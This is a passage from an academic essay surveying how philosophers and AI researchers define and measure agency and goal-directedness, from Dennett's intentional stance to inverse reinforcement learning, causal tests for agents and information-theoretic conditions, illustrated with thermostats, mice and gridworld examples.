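No history scores more than 1, so the thermostat behaved optimally. The same method works for the rock and the light switch. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories.

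Always heating remains optimal even if the environment is random. If those three readings come up with probability 0.2 when the heating stays on, always heating has an expected utility of 0.2. No policy can do better, because none can do more than return the right three actions with certainty. Randomness in the policy does matter, because a device that switches on with probability 0.9 at each step has only a 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 chance of returning all three actions. A device that always switches on would score higher.

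Even a random device can be described as maximising a utility function, if that function gives every history the same score and so makes every policy optimal. This construction causes trouble in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour which reward it is maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the key issue degeneracy, meaning that a single observed policy can be optimal under many different rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives a trivial example, a reward of zero everywhere.

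Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, under which all policies are equally good. It is less effective at ruling out a reward of 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. If the reward may depend on the action, this reward function separates the observed policy from the alternatives very sharply.

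Perhaps only simple goals should count. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they propose a much stronger hypothesis, that abilities such as perception, planning and memory arise from maximising one simple reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel avoids hunger by finding nuts, hiding them and remembering where they are. A reward for not being hungry is short to state and explains a lot of behaviour, whereas a reward that specified each of the squirrel's movements would be as long as the list of movements.

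Simplicity turns out not to be enough, at least for systems that may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the system's competence and biases. Three absurd pairs always fit the observed policy:

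- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Any pair that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs add only a little code to the policy, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also gives a pair of about the same length that fits the same policy. An ordinary thermostat could be described as wanting a warm room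 and choosing well, or as wanting a cold room and choosing as badly as possible.

This argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible pair in one character. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal for this reason. They conclude that inferring a system's goal requires assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot come from observing the system in any number of environments.

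More observation does help someone who already assumes that the system is pursuing a reward in a particular way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with "entropy regularisation", which adds a bonus for keeping one's choices random. Such an agent takes worse actions less often, but doesn't rule them out. If only one step matters and λ is the weight on randomness, its probabilities reveal the difference between two rewards:

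r(on) − r(off) = λ log [ π(on) / π(off) ]

For a device that heats nine times out of ten, the reward for "on" must therefore exceed the reward for "off" by λ log 9, or about 2.2λ. A zero reward would now fit only a device that heats half the time. With many steps the reward again becomes ambiguous, but Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two different discount rates for future rewards, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Their result helps to identify the reward a system is maximising, but it assumes that the system is maximising one, so it can't show whether a rock is doing so.

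Another difficulty is that a system can look goal-directed even when it has no influence over its supposed goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from a mouse looking for cheese in a maze and replace the mouse with a stone. Since the stone cannot move, its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour, and it looks like a perfect seeker of cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) deals with this by giving a score of zero to any system that cannot affect the utility in question. Rajcic and Søgaard respond with a mouse in a maze with a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, and they think that whether it "affects" its utility depends on how one models the maze.

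### A tool for analysing systems

Russell and Norvig can accept that the calculator fits, because they offer the concept of an agent only as a tool for analysis. They add that, in a sense, all engineers design artefacts that interact with the world. Artificial intelligence is at the end of the spectrum where the artefacts have a lot of computing power and the task requires nontrivial decisions. On this view, the interesting question is what anyone gains by calling the calculator an agent.

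Shoham reaches a similar position from a much richer definition. He defines an agent as an entity whose state somebody views as consisting of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. This excludes nothing, because one can view anything that way, and he concludes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". Talk of a light switch's beliefs "does not buy us anything", because we understand its mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

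He borrows a distinction from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, between when it is legitimate to ascribe mental states to a machine and when it is useful. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy observed that mental terms are easiest to apply to machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know little about.

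Even so, people can't attach mental words wherever they like. Shoham points out that if the labels were arbitrary, a programmer could swap "belief" and "commitment" without any loss, or call the components "F112" and "F358". He asks for a precise theory of the mental term, a demonstration that the machine's component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

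His example of success is a network of processors. Engineers already reasoned informally in sentences such as "processor A doesn't yet know that the network is back up". Researchers made this precise by saying that a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. This let them prove properties of communication protocols. They could have talked only about states, without the word "know", but the statements would have been complicated and hard to follow. A light switch could probably satisfy this definition too, since its position carries information about the last flick, but proving that wouldn't help an electrician understand the switch.

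Usefulness is an awkward criterion, though, because it depends on who is applying it. Shoham himself notes that people explain fewer things in terms of minds as they learn more, both in the history of science and as children grow up; at four to six, children may claim that clouds move because they follow us around. If agency is only a matter of usefulness to us, a chess program could stop being an agent once somebody fully understood its mechanism, even though the program had not changed.

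### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this criterion furthest, and he had an answer to that worry. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational in light of them.

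Suppose a chess program's opponent has just captured the program's queen with a piece that is now undefended. Predicting the reply from the computer's voltages is hopeless in practice, and predicting it from the code would mean repeating the program's calculations by hand. Somebody who assumes that the program wants to win and can see the board will predict within seconds that it will take the piece. This shortcut is risky, because a program with a bug may make a different move.

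The broken thermostat shows what happens when the assumption fails. In a hot room, the intentional stance and the design stance both predict that the thermostat will turn the heating off, because the room is already warm enough. But two of its contacts have fused together, so the heating stays on. An engineer who finds the fault can predict this from the physical stance.

The goal of staying on fits the broken thermostat's behavior perfectly, but it only restates what the engineer has found. The utility function U has the same defect in an extreme form, because writing it down requires already having the history h*, which leaves nothing to predict. Dennett discusses describing a lectern as wanting above all to stay where it is, and therefore staying there. He disqualifies the lectern because this description gives us no predictive power that we didn't have before.

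A rock is similar. If it wanted to reach the bottom of a hill, we would expect it to find a way out of any hollow in its path, but a rock that rolls into a hollow stays there. We could fix the prediction by saying that the rock only wants to move downhill from wherever it is, but then the supposed desire is a clumsy description of gravity.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are real features of the world. On his account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list once the corrections are added.

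For example, if we already have a record of a thermostat's 1,000 readings, listing its actions takes 1,000 bits, one for each "on" or "off". The rule "on when cold, off when warm" replaces the list. If the switch sticks and gives the wrong action ten times, we need about 78 more bits to specify which ten, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten steps out of 1,000. The rule and the list of errors together are still far shorter than 1,000 bits, whether or not anyone has noticed the rule.

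Dennett uses this idea to answer the worry that whether something is an agent depends on who is asking. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who didn't see this would have missed something real, even though they predicted the motion of every particle. Likewise, the chess program is still an agent after somebody understands its mechanism.

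A thing isn't an agent just because its record can be compressed. The broken thermostat's record can be compressed even further, to "always on." A description in terms of beliefs and desires has to improve on simpler descriptions, and for the ordinary thermostat it barely does. Dennett saw no sharp line between such a device and a system that clearly has beliefs.

Dennett's view also leaves some questions about goals unanswered. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same path. Adding a second piece or some bread might separate them, but we can always divide the goals more finely. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might fit equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that goal-directedness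 can't be an objective measure, because it only indicates the fit between a formal model and a system. This seems to go too far, since how well a particular model predicts the mouse isn't up to us, even if the choice of model may be.

### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) try to specify the choices that a verdict about agency depends on. They take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Adapting a general definition by Barandiaran and co-authors, they require the system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying each condition first requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. A system can therefore be an agent in one frame and not in another.

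The boundary between agent and environment is the clearest case. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. A person feeling their way across a dark room with the stick uses it much as they use their hand, so it makes sense to draw the boundary around both the person and the stick. If they are instead looking at the stick to see whether it is straight, they treat it as part of the environment.

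Researchers disagree about where an agent ends and its environment begins. Russell and Norvig count a person's eyes and hands as the agent's sensors and actuators. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making entity as the agent and treat everything else, including the body, as environment. In their squirrel example, the agent is the squirrel's brain, which receives sensations from the body and sends commands to it. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the traditional line between actions and observations can also move as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

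Moving the line between agent and environment can change the mathematics. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so it receives the full-size ones. The program runs the same way on either description.

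In Jiang's simplest example, two situations, A and B, are equally likely. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner doesn't distinguish A from B, and estimates that the action is worth 0.5. If the boundary excludes the difference between A and B from what the agent receives, there is one situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly right. If the agent receives the difference but ignores it, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both situations.

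The choice of description affects what theorists can prove. With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under one description and at least −0.5 under the other. The actual average is 0.5 under both, because there is nothing else the learner could do.

Moving the boundary can also change the best policy. If the agent receives everything in the computer's memory, including the state of the random number generator, its best policy uses that information to predict events that look random to anyone watching the screen. Jiang shows that demonstrations of this policy can be completely useless to a learner that receives only the screen.

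The second choice concerns the source of action. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall falls, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely on work by Kenton and colleagues, who look for agents in causal models and note that the result depends on the variables in the model. If a model of the demolition began when the bricks started to move, it would leave out the ball, and the wall would look more like the origin of its own fall.

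In Abel and colleagues' examples, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a reward that is always zero. Excluding such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as simplicity or Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. An ordinary thermostat adapts if any change of output is enough, since it responds when the room cools, but not if its rule has to change, since that rule is fixed. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They also draw on the theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that any agent can be described as switching among simpler agents.

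Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one, though they suspect that the building blocks for both already exist. Armstrong and Mindermann do prove a formal version of the claim about goals, that any policy is compatible with any reward function given a suitable planner. Jiang's examples establish that some quantities depend on the boundary. There is still no single definition that covers all four choices, and no theorem about agency itself. Rajcic and Søgaard's later paper reaches a similar conclusion about goals, but also by argument rather than proof.

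### Does depending on a frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but that doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on the frame, and it is a physical quantity. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are equally correct, but it would be wrong to say that the passenger is moving at 60 km/h relative to the ground.

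Speed is not a matter of opinion. Once we choose a frame, the answer is fixed, and we can convert it to another frame, here by adding 100. In everyday physics, some quantities are also the same in every such frame, such as the speed at which two passengers approach each other.

The boundary between agent and environment behaves similarly. Jiang finds that the value of an action, the best policy and the score of the best policy all depend on the boundary, but the average score of any *fixed* policy does not. We can estimate that average by running the program many times, without saying where the agent ends. The learning program's behaviour also stays the same wherever we draw the line. Jiang also constructs guarantees that hold for every boundary, much as a physicist looks for laws that hold in every frame.

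The comparison works less well for goals and adaptation. A physical frame specifies what we measure speed against, but not what counts as fast. Abel and colleagues' frames include standards for what counts as *meaningfully* pursuing a goal and which changes count as adaptation. Choosing these standards is closer to choosing a definition. Similarly, geographers can agree on a hill's height but disagree about whether it is a mountain because they use different standards. If every dependence on a definition counted as frame-dependence, nearly every property would be frame-dependent, and we would learn little about agency in particular by calling it frame-dependent.

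Abel and colleagues could reply that hills have heights, whereas nobody has found an equally uncontroversial quantity for agency. The predictive gain from the intentional stance is one candidate, and it would leave only the threshold to convention. But measuring it requires choosing which rival descriptions to compare and which language to measure their lengths in. Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, so for a long enough record of behaviour, a description that is much shorter than its rivals in one language is also shorter in any other. The constant can be enormous, though, and their results show that even fixing the language doesn't pick out one goal.

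"Arbitrary" therefore seems too strong. The argument establishes only that behaviour alone doesn't determine the frame. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose frames for their power to predict or explain, and a choice made for those reasons isn't arbitrary.

It also matters under how many frames something counts as an agent. Hunger helps to explain what a squirrel does whether we draw the boundary around its brain or its whole body, and whether we describe its goal as finding nuts or staying fed. The rock counts as an agent only if we choose its goal after seeing what it did, and then choose a standard of goal-pursuit lax enough for the result to pass. The same is true of the broken thermostat. We have to adjust the frame much less for the ordinary thermostat, because we can correctly predict from its supposed goal of a warm room what it will do when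 somebody opens a window.

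## Can a test tell agents from other systems?

Dennett gave no procedure for measuring how much the intentional stance improves on a simpler description. Researchers have since proposed tests that replace his case-by-case judgement with a calculation or an experiment, but these tests give different results even for a thermostat.

### Two explanations of one trajectory

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the choice between stances as a probability problem. An observer has a record of the inputs x a system received and the outputs y it returned, and considers two explanations. One is that the system is a "device", which follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. The other is that it is an "agent", which has a goal and returns the outputs that best serve that goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

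The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal, so each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates:

M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over rules d

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over goals u

Here d(y | x) is the probability of the recorded outputs under rule d, and π_u(y | x) is their probability if the system pursues goal u. The weights in each sum add up to 1. If the observer starts with even odds between the two explanations, Bayes' rule gives

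P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simulated maze of square cells. A triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule can depend on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. With six kinds of cell and four directions, there are 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device model also allows randomness in each situation. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. At each step it makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer averages over all values of ε.

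We can work out a small case by hand. Suppose the triangle moves ten steps straight along an open corridor, and each step is the only best move towards one of the balloons. An agent with that goal makes all ten moves with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages to 1/11 over all values of ε. The goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_agent is about 1/44. For a device, all ten moves happen in the same situation, and averaging over every possible habit in that situation gives 1/286. Therefore

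P(agent) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

The table below gives the gridworld results as negative log-likelihoods, −ln M, so a lower number means a better prediction. The last column applies the formula to these values.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 1 in 250 million |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
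| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the direct route, the difference between the two numbers is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, and the posterior probability is 944/945 ≈ 0.999.

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet the test classes it as the work of an agent even more strongly than the direct route. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the detours. A device would need a lot of luck to get there at all.

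One weakness of the test is that it has no third answer besides agent and device, which is the only reason it classes the random walk as a device with probability 0.92. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which beats both explanations.

The verdict can also depend on details of the agent model. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation scored 64.49, and a model of an agent with one fixed goal did worse, at 92.14. A model of an agent that could change its goal along the way did better than both, at 30.30. So a test that used only the fixed-goal model would have wrongly classed the triangle as a device.

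Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. In principle, the observer could consider every computable rule and every computable goal, and give less weight to those with longer programs. But a program for a device can include a routine that works out the best move for any goal. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the fixed length of that routine, and this difference matters less as the observer collects more data.

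Counting computing time against the devices reduces this problem. But the scheme doesn't count planning time against agents, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a handicap to compensate, for example by weighting a goal of length ℓ by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The data don't determine how large the handicap should be, and changing it could change whether a borderline system counts as an agent.

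They also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is borderline, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network can choose good moves without searching ahead. Its rule is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the test counts it as an agent even though it only reacts to the position on the board.

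### Changing what the actions do

A clockwork toy that can only go straight ahead would also score 0.87 in the corridor example if somebody happened to put it down facing a balloon. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) aims to exclude such accidents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

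Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. The mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chances of finding it are

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

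going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two values swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese switches to going left. The same happens if the experimenter changes only p, to 0.25, because the mouse now usually slips and should aim left to end up on the right. If both numbers change, going right is best again. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do well in two of these four cases without ever switching.

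The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same situation repeatedly until its behaviour settles, and only then recording its policy. The policy has to change, not just the action, so a thermostat's ordinary switching isn't enough.

The full procedure also identifies the agent's goal. The experimenter cuts one causal link at a time and checks what the mouse still responds to. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about. The experimenter can then label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

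The procedure can find more than one agent in a system. In actor-critic learning, one component picks actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to the rewards, so the procedure finds two agents with different goals. In a model of the same program with fewer variables, it finds only one.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct picture under certain assumptions. For example, each agent must choose a best policy after every change, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. When the assumptions don't hold, the procedure can fail, for instance by merging a person and a robot into a single agent if they share exactly the same goal. Perfect adaptation is also a lot to assume of real agents. A person riding a bicycle with reversed steering keeps falling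 off even though they know that the handlebars work differently.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

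They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error in training and then keep a fixed policy. If somebody swapped the effects of "left" and "right", such a system would keep pressing the wrong button. Retraining it in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so the training process and the policy together pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it also lets many other things pass the test. A cork doesn't adapt to the neck of a bottle, but its maker would have cut a wider cork for a wider neck, so the cork and its maker together pass just as the thermostat and its designers do. Most people would say that the maker is the agent and the cork is a product, and they could say the same about the designers and the thermostat.

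### Two objections to the comparison of predictions

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the test that Orseau and colleagues proposed. The first concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. The mouse on the ice only chooses between left and right, and no description of that choice could be shorter than the choice itself.

Repeating the experiment doesn't help us tell whether the mouse is an agent or a device. Suppose the mouse starts in the middle square and goes right in each of T trials. By the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, with the left and right squares as the two possible goals, the probability of this result is exactly 1/(T + 1) under both explanations. The odds between agent and device are still even after a thousand trials, so changing the ice once would be more informative.

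The second objection is that the test uses only what the system actually did, so a system that produces the best result by accident can pass as an agent, like the clockwork toy facing a balloon. This objection is weaker if there is plenty of varied data. An observer who put the toy down facing several different ways would see it miss the balloon, and the device explanation would soon fit the data better. But changing the toy's direction is already an experiment, which is what Kenton and colleagues recommend.

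The frozen Go network separates the two approaches more clearly. It plays well from a great many positions, so varied data would keep favouring the agent explanation. But it wouldn't adapt if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues would count the network as an agent because its goal predicts its moves, while Kenton and colleagues would exclude it because its goal influenced its policy only during training.

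### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Both of these tests work from the outside. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume instead that the observer knows how the machine works inside. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the true state of the world is hidden and the decider receives only clues about it. Biehl and Virgo ask whether the observer can interpret each internal state of the machine as a belief about the hidden state. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

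- whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief must change as Bayes' rule requires;
- in every state, the machine's output must be the best action for the task, given the belief.

They call the machine and the task together an agent. Their example comes from a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. When m is at least 0.1188, the machine returns output 2, and an input of 1 then changes m to

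9/5 − 72/(5m + 60)

If m is 0.5, the new value is 0.648. This formula has nothing obvious to do with beliefs, but we can check it against the task. After output 2, the world is next in state 1 with probability 0.5 if it was in state 1 before, and 0.4 if it was in state 2. A belief of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.45 before the input arrives. An input of 1 has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, so Bayes' rule gives

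(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The machine can thus have a consistent belief without containing anything that looks like a calculation with probabilities. The belief doesn't have to be true, because the definition refers only to the machine and the task, not to how the real world works. The definition also doesn't depend on how the machine came about, which Biehl and Virgo mention as a difference from Kenton and colleagues. But it is strict in requiring exact updating by Bayes' rule and optimal actions, so few animals or people would qualify.

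The main difficulty is that a machine can have many interpretations. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), an earlier paper on beliefs without actions, gives the example of a machine with two possible inputs that stores only how many more of one it has received than of the other. It can be read as working out which of two bent coins somebody is tossing. If the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, a lead of three heads means odds of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1 that the coin is the one favouring heads. But the counter can also be read as dealing with coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time. The same lead then means odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, and nothing inside the counter determines which of these beliefs it has.

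Virgo and colleagues also note that every machine has a trivial interpretation, which attributes to it no beliefs about anything that could vary. For a machine with finitely many states, any other interpretation requires some transitions between states to be impossible. Such a machine therefore has only the trivial interpretation if random jitter can take it from any state to any other after any input.

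Biehl and Virgo's two conditions do little to exclude deterministic machines. For any such machine, we can invent a task in which the hidden state of the world is always a copy of the machine's own state, so the machine's "belief" is always certain and correct. If the reward is 1 for whatever the machine does and 0 for anything else, both conditions hold, and any deterministic machine, even a broken thermostat, qualifies as an agent with this task.

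Machines that act at random fail the test. Suppose a machine moves at random to one of two states after the same input. Bayes' rule gives only one new belief, so both states must stand for that belief, and the machine must output the best action for that belief in both. A machine that picks left or right by an internal coin toss breaks this condition.

### Is there a class of agents to find?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to external behaviour and ask which policies are optimal for some combination of beliefs and a goal. They represent the combination as an imaginary environment with a success signal, and the system never receives this signal. The goal attributed to the system is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once.

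As with utility functions over whole histories, every policy is optimal for at least one such environment, though sometimes a trivial one. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the *only* optimal policy for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, there is an environment where departing from it makes success impossible from then on, so the policy is the only optimal one. A random policy, by contrast, is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, the policies in it must be optimal too, so the mixture can't be the only one.

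McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because being optimal for some goal doesn't set behaviour apart in any way an observer could test for. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say their work calls into question whether the method in *Agents and Devices* can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in their framework. Suppose a system has already succeeded with probability 0.9, but can't tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, action A would bring a second success, and if it has failed, only action B can still help. To maximise the chance of succeeding at least once, it should choose B, because A helps only if it has already succeeded. An observer who watched it choose B might conclude that it believed it had failed. McGregor and colleagues show that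 it is always permissible to treat the system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, whether or not it has.

The theorem about deterministic policies depends on the system having no limits on its memory or computing power. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed one. Suppose leaving at the first exit always fails, leaving at the second always succeeds, and driving past both succeeds with probability 1/4. If he always leaves at the exit he sees, he never succeeds. If he never leaves, his chance is 1/4. If he leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, his chance rises to

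(2/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3

This random policy does better than any other policy that uses no memory, so random behaviour can be a sign that an agent without memory has a goal.

The no-go theorem seems less damaging to the test in *Agents and Devices* than it first appears. Orseau and colleagues test whether a limited set of goals predicts the behaviour better than a set of rules does, not whether some goal fits. Their goals are four balloons, and don't include the goal of doing exactly what the system does. Adding a goal for every possible path would spread the weight so thinly that none of them would predict much. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet show which interpretations are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limited computing power. The theorem does confirm that the observer has to restrict which goals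 count, as with reference frames.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Some researchers avoid sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), give a system a score for each goal that it might have. They start from policies that are as random as possible for the amount of success they achieve, and pick the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is the average improvement in prediction over guessing:

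score = E [ log π_goal(a) − log (1/n) ]

Here a is the system's action, n is the number of actions available, and π_goal(a) is the probability of that action under the best-fitting policy, given what the system has observed.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. A guesser gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The best-fitting policy gives 0.8 to the direction of the cheese, so the score in bits is

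0.8 log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin scores 0. An ordinary thermostat also scores 1 bit for the goal of heating only cold rooms. It does better on this test than on Orseau and colleagues' because this test compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, whereas theirs compares them with a simple rule that predicts the thermostat equally well.

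This approach scores random behaviour separately, so a random walker doesn't have to count as a device. But the score depends on which goals the observer tries. If the observer can choose "the heater is on" as the goal, the broken thermostat gets the maximum score.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by its results instead of its actions. Such a system is a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, and gets back on course after a disturbance. A house with a working thermostat fits this definition, since the temperature returns to about 20°C after somebody opens and closes a window. So does a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.

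Flint's definition doesn't require a boundary between agent and environment, which avoids one of the choices in a reference frame, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it leaves open which part of the optimising system is the agent. Flint also considers whether a system could be redirected towards a different target. This helps to distinguish the house from the bowl, because a householder can change the target temperature by turning a dial slightly, while moving the bowl's lowest point requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this test is enough to locate the agent, since interfering with almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.

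### Does an agent have to be unpredictable?

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose three conditions that use no goals at all. Three of the five researchers work at Semarx Research, a private company. They write S for the state that is available to the system, A for its action and S′ for the state that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The conditions are:

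- *choice*: H(A | S) > 0, so the state doesn't completely determine the action;
- *effect*: I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action makes a difference to what follows;
- *asymmetry*: H(S′ | S, A) ≠ H(S, A | S′), so predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

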